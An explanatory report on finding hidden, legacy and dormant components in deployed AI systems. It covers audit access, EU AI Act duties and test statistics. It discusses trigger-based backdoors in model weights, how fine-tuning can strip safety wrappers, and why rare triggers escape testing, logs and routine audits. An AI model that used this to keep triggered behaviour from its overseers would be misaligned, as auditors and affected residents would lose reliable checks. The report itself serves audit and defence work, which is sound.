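# Detecting hidden and legacy components in deployed AI systems: compliance monitoring and audits

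## What hidden, legacy and dormant components are

A deployed AI system is an AI product in use, such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, together with the software and settings that run it. Developers often swap models, patch code, add filters and leave old parts in place, and they do not always update the documentation. As a result, a system can contain parts that are missing from its records or left over from an earlier version, and some of these act only under rare conditions.

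Regulators and customers learn about a system mostly through compliance monitoring, which consists of the routine tests, documents, logs and reports a provider uses to show that it meets its legal or contractual duties. An audit is an examination by someone other than the builders, and it may go beyond the evidence the provider chose to supply. The type of an unrecorded component and what makes it run determine whether compliance monitoring can reveal it and what an auditor would have to inspect to find it.

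### The parts of a deployed system

A request to a chatbot typically passes through several pieces of software before an answer appears. An input filter may block it. If there is a router, it picks which of several models will answer. Serving code, the ordinary software around the model, joins the user's message to a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and perhaps to documents from a database. The model then computes a reply from its weights, the numbers that training produced. Sometimes it also uses an adapter, a small extra set of trained numbers that adjusts the weights for a particular job. The model may call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and an output filter may alter or withhold the result. Settings control the process, including how random the wording is, which tools are on and which model a given name refers to.

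A programmer can read code line by line, so a rule about one company's name would appear as a line that mentions the company. A model's weights are large tables of numbers, and the model can learn the same rule without any entry that a reader would recognise as the rule. In a February 2026 post on detecting tampered models, Microsoft points out that code tampering is a familiar risk for which malware scanners exist, while behaviour stored in the weights requires other methods.

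OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a commercial system with several of these parts. A router sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from real use. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over. One product name thus covers several sets of weights, and the set that answers can depend on the time and the user. The "pro" version is the reasoning model run with more parallel computation. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations under that setting because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be strong proxies.

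The boundary between an AI model and the system around it is not fully settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from OECD texts, and that successive editions of those texts blurred the boundary. They propose that the model consists only of its trained parameters and its architecture, which specifies exactly how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. Under this definition, an adapter is part of the model, but the system prompt, retrieval database and randomness setting are not. A filter may be part of the model only if it contains trained parameters.

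An auditor whose contract covers "the model" can do thorough work and never see the prompt, the router or a reserve model. The title of a provider's document is also an unreliable guide to its scope. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

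For detection, a component is any separable part of a deployed system that can change its output: a model, an adapter, a code branch, a setting, a prompt, a filter or a tool. The term also covers a learned behaviour with its own activation condition, even though nobody can delete such a behaviour from the weights like a file. Sun and colleagues use the term more narrowly, treating the randomness control as a setting and not as a component. The wider sense is more useful here because a wrong answer affects the person who receives it equally whether a setting or a filter caused it. Matsuoka (2026) reaches a similar position from a security perspective in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He takes the complete system as the unit to assess because a dormant condition can sit in the weights, an agent's stored memory, a tool's description or a configuration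 file.

### What an assessor can see

Audits differ in how much of a system the auditor may examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor read a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The paper also includes fine-tuning under white-box access, which means training the model a little further and observing what changes. Grey-box access falls in between and might include, for instance, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. "Outside-the-box access" covers the material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

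Black-box queries show how the assembled system behaved on the inputs the auditor tried. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this level of access, because the evidence comes from the system being audited and reflects its behaviour in practice. However, the auditor cannot tell which component produced a given output. A harmless reply may have come from the model, or a filter may have replaced something worse, and Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot study the filter separately. Access to the weights lets the auditor examine the model on its own, but not the components around it.

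Documentation covers what the provider knew about and chose to write down. Training data contains the examples that shaped the model's weights, so an unusual pattern in them can point an auditor to an unusual behaviour that would be hard to find by inspecting the weights.

Definitions of white-box access differ. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the source code and the training procedure but typically not the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box material. An auditor who reports "white-box access" may therefore or may not have seen the serving code. This matters a great deal when looking for hidden and legacy components, because leftover scripts and routing rules are in the serving code.

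An auditor may also need something to compare the system with. A reference model is a trusted earlier copy of a model that can be compared with a later one. A provenance record is evidence of where a component came from, what people or programs did to it, and whether the copy in use is the one on record. Users of a detection method also need to know its false alarm rate, the share of clean systems that it wrongly flags.

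### Hidden, legacy, dormant, deactivated and dead

A hidden component is one that is missing from the records given to the person assessing the system, whether by intent or by oversight. A component can therefore be hidden from a regulator even if every engineer on the maintenance team knows about it. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the closely related idea of hidden functionality as functionality that is undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable through any interface obvious to users or administrators. The entry covers malicious code, but also hidden games and fixed accounts that developers left in for convenience, so calling something hidden does not imply wrongdoing.

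A legacy component is one that remains from an earlier version after its original purpose has ended. It need not be hidden and can be fully documented. NASA, for example, expects an engineering analysis of any unused code that a team finds, covering what the code does and what it would cost to keep or remove it. If the team recommends keeping the code, the analysis also gives the reasons and explains why the code does not endanger the mission.

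A dormant component runs only under a condition that rarely occurs, called its trigger. A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Not every dormant behaviour is a backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges that benign failures in building a model could also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions.

The remaining two terms come from ordinary software engineering. Dead code is code that no input or setting can cause to run. Deactivated code is code that a setting switches off and that would run if the setting changed. The aviation software standard DO-178B makes nearly the same distinction, as quoted in *Proposed revision of 6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code* (Keaton, 2010), a draft for an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages. Under the standard, dead code cannot execute in an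 operational configuration and traces to no requirement. Deactivated code is included by design, and its developers either never meant it to run in this product or meant it to run only in certain configurations. Keaton also lists kinds of code that can legitimately be kept even though they do not normally run, including diagnostic routines, unneeded parts of a shared library, and defensive code that executes only after a hardware failure. Under the definitions used here, the defensive code is dormant, since a failure would start it.

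Audit documents define these terms differently, so a reader has to check each document's definitions. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same thing, and includes unused configuration items and results that are never read. This is reasonable for a maintenance team that wants a tidy code base, but anyone trying to detect hidden components needs to distinguish dormant scripts, which will one day run without anyone touching the system, from dead ones, which will not.

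Dead code cannot change the output, so strictly it is not a component. It still belongs in an audit, partly because someone has to verify that it is dead in a particular deployment. MITRE's *Dead Code Elimination* notes that code may be unreachable only under certain run-time conditions, so another copy of the same program may reach it. Developers also misjudge what is dead. Keaton describes how, in programming languages that choose the best match among functions of the same name, a function that its author believed unused can run in place of the intended one. Dead code can also be code that should run. SEI CERT, which publishes secure coding standards, cites a 2014 flaw in which one stray line caused a program to skip the call that verified a digital signature, even though the call was still visible in the source code.

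### Who knows about a component, and when it can run

The definitions classify a component by whether it is in the assessor's records and by the condition under which it runs. The two are independent, as the examples in this table show. Examples without a named source are illustrative.

| When it can run | In the assessor's records | Missing from the assessor's records |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | The router that OpenAI describes in its system card | An undisclosed remote-login service, on by default, in a wireless access point that MITRE lists |
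| Under a rare condition (dormant) | A documented reserve model that answers when the main one is overloaded | A learned behaviour that appears only when a user names one company |
| After a change of setting (deactivated) | A diagnostic routine that engineers keep with a written justification | An old pricing rule behind a flag that no document lists |
| Never (dead) | An uncalled library function that a code review noted | A leftover script that nothing calls and nobody listed |

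Hidden components need not be rare or dormant, as the access point shows. Its manual gave the web interface as the only way to configure the device, but the login service was active from the start. Legacy status is a separate property that components in any row of the table can have.

A component may be missing from the records because the provider knowingly left it out, because an engineer remembers it but the compliance team does not, or because nobody knows about it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that models may acquire obscure undesirable capabilities, unknown to their developers, as they grow and train on more kinds of data. A well-designed questionnaire can uncover a component that an engineer remembers, but not a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

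A claim that a component is dormant also has to specify the traffic, or the set of tests, in which the condition that activates it is rare. For example, smaller models take over when GPT-5 users reach their usage limit. These models are dormant for someone who asks one question a week but run routinely for a heavy user.

### Hard cases

A learned behaviour counts as a separate component when someone can state the condition that activates it and the output changes with that condition. For example, an assistant might answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the user adds one company's name. Every model fails on some inputs, so a definition that counted each failure as a component would be useless. Suppose an assistant garbles addresses in a script that was scarce in its training data, and the errors grow gradually as the addresses become more unusual, with no consistent pattern. This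 is a weakness of the model as a whole, not a separate component. Both kinds of error may have innocent origins. A single wrong answer is not enough to tell them apart, so an auditor has to vary the input around the error before classifying it, and some cases will stay unclear.

A documented feature that nobody remembers is easier to classify. If the assessor's file includes the page that describes it, the feature is not hidden, though it may well be legacy and dormant. If the page exists only in an archive that the provider did not hand over, the feature is hidden from that assessor, even if the provider acted in good faith.

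Developers commonly fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, which may suppress the underlying ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capability and typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. When they trained the model further on a task where the suppressed capability was relevant, it returned after only a few training steps. A developer can therefore remove a safety wrapper by accident while adapting a model to an apparently unrelated job. The study used artificially well-defined tasks, which make the mechanism clear but leave open how far the result applies to commercial assistants.

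Some evidence suggests that suppression can go deeper than this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports on 6.9-billion-parameter language models whose developers built in safety during initial training by filtering the data. These models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats.

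*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a standard for complete removal of a capability: restoring it should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A capability that meets this standard is no longer part of the system. A capability that the model only refuses to use is a dormant component if some input to the deployed system can still elicit it. A capability that only further training would restore resembles deactivated code. It cannot act in the current system, but the next update may restore it, so an assessor has good reason to record it. Telling these cases apart generally requires access to the weights.

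An older model that answers when the main one is unavailable is a component with its own weights. It is legacy because it no longer serves as the main model, and dormant as long as outages are rare. Such arrangements are common and often public. In June 2026 Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that lets users name up to three fallback models, which the software tries in order when the primary model is overloaded or unavailable. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the manual page for the same product, explains that the software also switches models automatically when the safety classifiers of Anthropic's Fable models flag a request. The page also shows that a model name can refer to different models on different platforms. "Opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry platform, where the older model answers every request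 under that name and so is not dormant. Anyone who has the page can see this, but if a company builds a product on such a service and lists only "Opus" in its compliance file, its assessor cannot tell which model answers.

### An invented example

Suppose that a county benefits office runs an assistant that tells residents whether they probably qualify for help with rent. The office, the assistant and its provider are invented. The provider gives the office's auditor a file that lists the main model, the system prompt, the current eligibility script (a short program that the model calls as a tool to apply the income limits) and an output filter. The file omits four further items:

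| Item | Status | Where it is | Can a query from outside reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An old eligibility script that nothing can call | Dead; a leftover from an earlier version | Serving code | No |
| B. A second old eligibility script, behind a settings flag that is now off | Deactivated; legacy | Serving code and settings | Only after someone changes the flag |
| C. An older model that answers under heavy load | Dormant; legacy | Its own weights, plus a routing rule in the serving code | Yes, during heavy load |
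| D. A learned behaviour that changes the answer when a resident names one particular employer | Dormant; origin unknown | The main model's weights | Yes, if the query names that employer |

The old script A contains outdated income limits, but no resident can receive an answer from it. Script B contains similarly outdated rules, and a single configuration change would put it into use. The older model C answers some residents, most likely on the busiest days, and the auditor has never assessed it. The employer behaviour D turns a probable yes into a probable no when the other facts of the case are the same. It is a backdoor if somebody planted it, but it could equally be a by-product of old case files in the training data, and the resident gets the same wrong answer either way.

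An auditor with only the main model's weights could at best find the employer behaviour. An auditor with the serving code and settings but no weights could find both old scripts and the rule that sends requests to the older model, but would find no code that corresponds to the employer behaviour.

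## What compliance rules make providers test, record and disclose

An auditor of the invented benefits assistant starts from the file that the provider hands over, and what it contains depends largely on the law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 specifies the contents in detail. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores creditworthiness or assesses eligibility for public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

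The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The EU's Official Journal published the amendments on 24 July 2026, and they came into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the full text of the Act.

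### When the duties begin

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to question those providers and evaluate their models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

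The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of October 2026, the Act does not yet oblige any provider to write the documents or keep the logs it prescribes for high-risk systems. The articles on post-release monitoring and authorities' access formally apply already, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027.

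### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The documentation must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies that the provider used or modified. It must explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other", describe the origin of the training data, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also describe relevant changes the provider made during the system's life. The provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after release. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

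Annex IV requires a description of the system's architecture, which is close to an inventory of components, but it does not explicitly require the description to list every part. A reserve model belongs in the description because it produces some of the system's answers. A provider could omit a script that no other code calls and still describe the architecture correctly, because the script feeds into nothing. The annex also does not require the provider to search the code, settings or weights for parts missing from the description.

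Providers of high-risk systems must also register them in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Each entry describes "the components and functions supported through this AI system" and gives a "basic and concise" account of the system's data and operating logic. An outsider could compare the entry with the product's behaviour, but it is too short to list every component.

Many components come from other companies. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds on a commercial model can therefore insist on knowing which version is in use and when the supplier switches to another. The provider has to find this out itself if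 it uses an open-source filter or script.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes software that would check compliance continuously. Such a checker, the paper notes, can pass a non-compliant system if its input is outdated or omits the facts that show the problem. The paper also notes that AI systems routinely contain dozens of models, often from outside suppliers, and that verifying a supplier's information without direct access to what it describes remains an open problem. These limits apply equally to human assessors who rely on supplied documents.

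### Tests and logs

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers must also identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. The required tests cover declared functions, so a provider that does not know about a second eligibility script has no reason to test it and can meet the article's requirements without doing so.

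Two other articles go a little further. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. Such attacks can put a backdoor in a model, so this is the closest the Act comes to requiring a search for hidden behaviour. However, the duty doesn't cover an unwanted rule that a model learned by accident from old case files, because that is not an attack. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This examination might catch an accidental rule about ethnicity or sex, but an examiner has less reason to look for one about a particular employer.

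Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after release. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the database searched. For a benefits or hiring system, the provider decides which events are relevant. The article does not expressly require the log to name the model, script or filter that produced an answer, so a lawful log can be useless for finding a reserve model.

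Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while the documentation must be kept for ten years. If a reserve model answers only during a rush of applications each January and an inspector arrives in September, the provider may already have lawfully deleted every log of the model's work, unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer storage.

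### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether the system still complies. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical file. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council present the change as giving providers more flexibility. As a result, the provider largely decides whether its plan separates results by hour, model version or type of applicant, breakdowns that could expose a component that acts only some of the time.

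When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes. This preserves evidence that would help an investigator trace a harmful output to an unrecorded component. The process begins only once somebody has noticed the harm and connected it with the system.

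### Who checks the file

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit, education and public benefits, Article 43 has the provider carry out this assessment itself, with no outsider involved. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that file. If the file omits a component because the compliance team has never heard of it, the same team will probably check the file against its own understanding of the system and miss the omission.

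The procedure in Annex VII is much more thorough. It involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the technical file and can, where relevant, get full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. After exhausting other reasonable means, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters (white-box access). It audits the provider periodically and may run additional tests during those audits.

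Few of the systems in Annex III will go through the Annex VII procedure. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III subject to outside assessment, and even their providers may do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The Commission has the power to extend the procedure to the other uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products such as medical devices, whether an outside body takes part depends on the product's own legislation.

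### What an authority may demand

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act once products are on sale. A provider that receives a reasoned request from them must hand over the information needed to demonstrate conformity and give access to any logs under its control. Article 74 also gives the authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and only as far as their task requires.

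Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". This requirement can make hidden components hard to detect, because documentation that omits an old script may look complete and give the authority no grounds to ask for the code. In practice, an inspector would first need a complaint, an odd test result or a contradiction between documents.

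It is also unclear whether Article 74 covers model weights, because it mentions source code, whereas Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to trained models and their parameters. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, has a broader power. Since the 2026 amendment, it has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a, it can order companies to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain relevant data. A national authority would normally supervise a benefits assistant that a small firm builds on someone else's model. If that authority cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must pass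 on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it may request the documentation that the Act requires from their providers and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and data. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and, where applicable, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).

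Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through a programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to cover inspection of the weights, although the article does not name them. These articles impose no routine duty to list every component or look for undisclosed functions, but they let the Commission conduct such a search when it has a reason.

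### Systems already on the market

Legacy components are most likely to accumulate in old systems, many of which the Act exempts. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". For Annex III uses, the cut-off is 2 December 2027.

According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If that unit lawfully did so before the cut-off, the provider may keep selling others of the same type without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. Under the present text, a company could release a hiring system in 2026 and still sell it in 2035 without ever writing the technical file.

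Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. A privately used hiring or credit system has no such deadline, and the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly.

Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing a hiring system's main model with a very different one would probably qualify, while correcting a spelling mistake on a screen would not. Switching an old script back on is harder to classify, because it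 might involve changing only one setting and still alter who receives a favourable answer.

The provider makes this judgement first, and it can judge only the changes it knows about. If a supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged name, or an engineer alters a routing rule without recording it, the design may have changed significantly without anyone starting an assessment. An exempt system also has no initial conformity assessment to compare with. So the rule relies on change records that the Act did not require while the system was exempt.

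### American state laws and an Australian standard

American state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rely mainly on publication. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model they release, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither law requires developers to inventory the components in a deployed product or search for undisclosed functions. The public learns about testing from the developer's own account of its assessments. Both laws address catastrophic harm, so outdated income limits in a benefits assistant would fall outside their purpose.

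Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor may notice what a developer has overlooked, but requiring an audit does not in itself require anyone to list components or look for undisclosed ones. If auditors only had to compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan, they could do so without reading the routing code.

*Statement 29* of Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies to verify that a system follows coding standards. They must use both static analysis, which examines the source code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes the code while it runs. Agencies must also test the whole system for well-known vulnerabilities. The statement says that traditional analysis tools have limits when applied to AI models and advises agencies to consider tools built for the purpose.

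Under *Statement 26* of the same standard, agencies "should" measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. This can reveal untested code, including dead and deactivated scripts. Agencies "must" also define how they decide whether a test has passed, and the listed methods include comparison with a reference system, which may be an earlier version. Such a comparison can expose behaviour introduced by an update, but it can miss legacy behaviour that both versions share.

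Metamorphic testing, another of the listed methods, checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. For example, if an applicant's employer has no bearing on eligibility, adding the employer's name should not change a benefits assistant's answer. The tester does not need to know the right answer to each case, but does have to think of varying that particular fact.

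Neither statement requires an inventory of components, and the stated purpose of the code analysis is to check coding standards. But the code analysis requirement is the only rule compared here that makes reading the code part of routine testing. Under the EU Act, a market surveillance authority can access the code only after other checks have failed.

### The benefits office under routine monitoring

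Suppose the invented benefits office is in an EU country and its provider releases the assistant in 2028. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, so the assistant is probably high-risk. The provider might argue that the assistant only informs residents and so falls under an exception. It would then have to register that claim with a short summary of its reasons, and the authority could review the classification. In this example, the provider accepts the high-risk label and does the conformity assessment itself, as the Act allows.

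All four parts missing from the provider's file could pass through this process unnoticed if the provider did not know about them. If it did know, the table shows which record would reveal each part to an assessor.

| Part | Record that would reveal it if the provider knew | If the provider did not know |
|---|---|---|
| A. Old script that nothing can call | Perhaps the history of changes; the architecture description need not mention it | Unnoticed |
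| B. Old script behind a flag that is off | Architecture description and history of changes | Unnoticed while the flag is off |
| C. Older model that answers under heavy load | Architecture description, software versions, and logs that name the model | Unnoticed unless the logs name the model or the monitoring separates busy periods |
| D. Learned behaviour tied to one employer | Test reports and the list of known limitations | Unnoticed unless a test or complaint happens to involve that employer |

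Script A is dead, so tests of the running system cannot reach it and it produces no events to log. Tests and logs also miss script B while its flag is off. If an engineer turned the flag on, a good log would record the change, and the monitoring data might show a shift in the answers. By then, some residents would have received answers based on the old income limits.

Routine records are best placed to catch the older model, C, because it runs regularly and someone wrote the rule that sends requests to it. The Act mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust, so a provider has no reason to conceal one. Average error rates may still hide model C. Suppose the main model gets 4 per cent of answers wrong, and the older model gets 10 per cent wrong but handles only 2 per cent of requests. The overall error rate rises from 4 to 4.12 per cent, a difference that could easily disappear through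 rounding in a monthly report. A log entry naming the model behind each answer would show when model C was used.

No engineer wrote a rule for the employer behaviour D, so the provider has nothing to copy into the file. Pre-release tests would reveal the behaviour only if they included an otherwise eligible resident who names that employer. After release, a resident who receives a wrong decision can complain to the market surveillance authority, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when the decision significantly affects them. But this assistant only tells residents whether they will probably qualify, and someone who hears "probably not" may never apply. There would then be no decision to explain and little reason to complain. If the logs keep the questions, an analyst who thinks to sort the answers by employer before the logs expire could find the pattern.

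The release date also affects when the Act's requirements apply. If the provider had put the same assistant on the market in November 2027 and left its design unchanged, the Act would not require the technical file, the logs or the monitoring plan until August 2030.

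## Why passing tests does not show that a component is absent

The provider of the benefits assistant could run thousands of test cases, pass every one and report the result honestly without ever naming the employer that changes the assistant's answer. The same can happen with any dormant component when four premises hold:

1. The system behaves normally unless the trigger is present.
2. The trigger is rare in the tests.
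3. The number of tests is finite.
4. The tester has no other clue about where to look.

If a component activates only on a rare trigger that the provider's tests are unlikely to include, a system that contains it is almost as likely to pass as one that does not. Passing therefore gives an assessor little reason to think that the component is absent. This evidence is weaker when the trigger is rarer or the provider runs fewer tests.

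### How many tests it takes

Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that a single test contains the trigger, and let m be the number of tests. If the tests are independent, each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^m

With a trigger that appears in one test in a million, 10,000 tests hit it about 1 per cent of the time.

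To find out how many tests are enough, let η (eta) be the chance of missing the trigger that the tester is willing to accept. For 95 per cent confidence, η is 0.05. The tester needs (1 − ε)^m to be no larger than η, which for small ε takes about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, a one-in-a-million trigger needs about 3 million tests.

| Trigger appears in one test out of | Chance that 10,000 tests hit it | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
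|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | About 300,000 | About 460,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula and gives 2,996 and 4,606 tests for a one-in-a-thousand trigger. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an older work on conventional software, gives 4.61 million as the number of successful tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim at 99 per cent confidence, which also agrees with the table. The first hit comes after 1/ε tests on average, but a tester who stops then has only a 63 per cent chance of having seen one.

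Running three million queries at one second each would take one machine about 35 days, and more machines would shorten that. Checking the answers would take much longer, since a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours. Butler and Finelli met the same obstacle at NASA, where the tolerable failure rates are very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they concluded that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software.

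The formulas count a test as a success if it contains the trigger, but detection also requires the component to act and a reviewer to notice. A wrong "probably not" from the benefits assistant looks the same as a correct one, so a reviewer who does not recalculate the case will pass it. If reviewers notice one such answer in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests, or about 30 million for the one-in-a-million trigger.

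A clean record supports a limited claim. If n tests produce no event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the event's probability is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for drug trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment is free of the effect. If the benefits assistant passes 10,000 tests, the upper limit is about 3 visible faults per 10,000 similar queries. At that rate, it could still give about 300 wrong answers a year if it handles a million such queries.

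Clean test results are much weaker evidence against a component that rarely triggers than against one that triggers often. If an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a system contains a component with a one-in-a-million chance of triggering in each test, then by Bayes' theorem 10,000 clean tests should lower her suspicion only to 9.9 per cent. If the chance were one in a thousand, the same tests would lower her suspicion to about one in 200,000.

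If ε is zero, no number of tests will reveal the component. ε is zero for the benefits office's second old script while its flag is off, and for the older model if the provider tests only at quiet times.

### When use differs from testing

A trigger that is rare in the tests may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. The test results are almost no evidence of how safe the car is for that customer, even though nobody has concealed anything.

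Srivastava asks how accurately a tester with black-box access can estimate the average harm that a system will do in use. The answer depends on four quantities:

- ε is the highest probability that one test contains the trigger.
- δ (delta) is the lowest probability that one real use contains it, and is larger than ε.
- L is the gap between the average harm when the trigger is present and when it is absent, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1.
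- m is the number of tests.

A passive tester draws all m tests independently from the test distribution, without adjusting them to earlier answers. Whatever method this tester uses, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

for at least one of two systems. One of these systems is safe, and the other differs from it only when the trigger is present. Their average harms in use therefore differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same results from both. The tester then has no better than an even chance of landing on the right side of the midpoint between the two harms, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the gap. A half times a half gives the quarter in the formula. When mε, the expected number of hits, is no more than 1/6, the error is at least 5δL/24.

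Suppose the assistant gets 4 per cent of ordinary answers wrong and is always wrong when a resident names the employer, so L is 0.96. The employer's name appears in one test in a million, but 5 per cent of real residents mention it because the firm is large. The true error rate in use is 8.8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a system without the behaviour. With 10,000 tests, the formula gives an expected estimation error of at least 1.2 percentage points for one of these two systems. The tester will most likely report 4 per cent for both.

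An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers and need not stay within the test distribution. For this case Srivastava considers triggers that a random draw has spread over all possible inputs, so that the tester has no pattern to follow. Every new question then has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the tester chose it, and the chance of any hit in m questions is at most mε. The expected error in the worst case is at least

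(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

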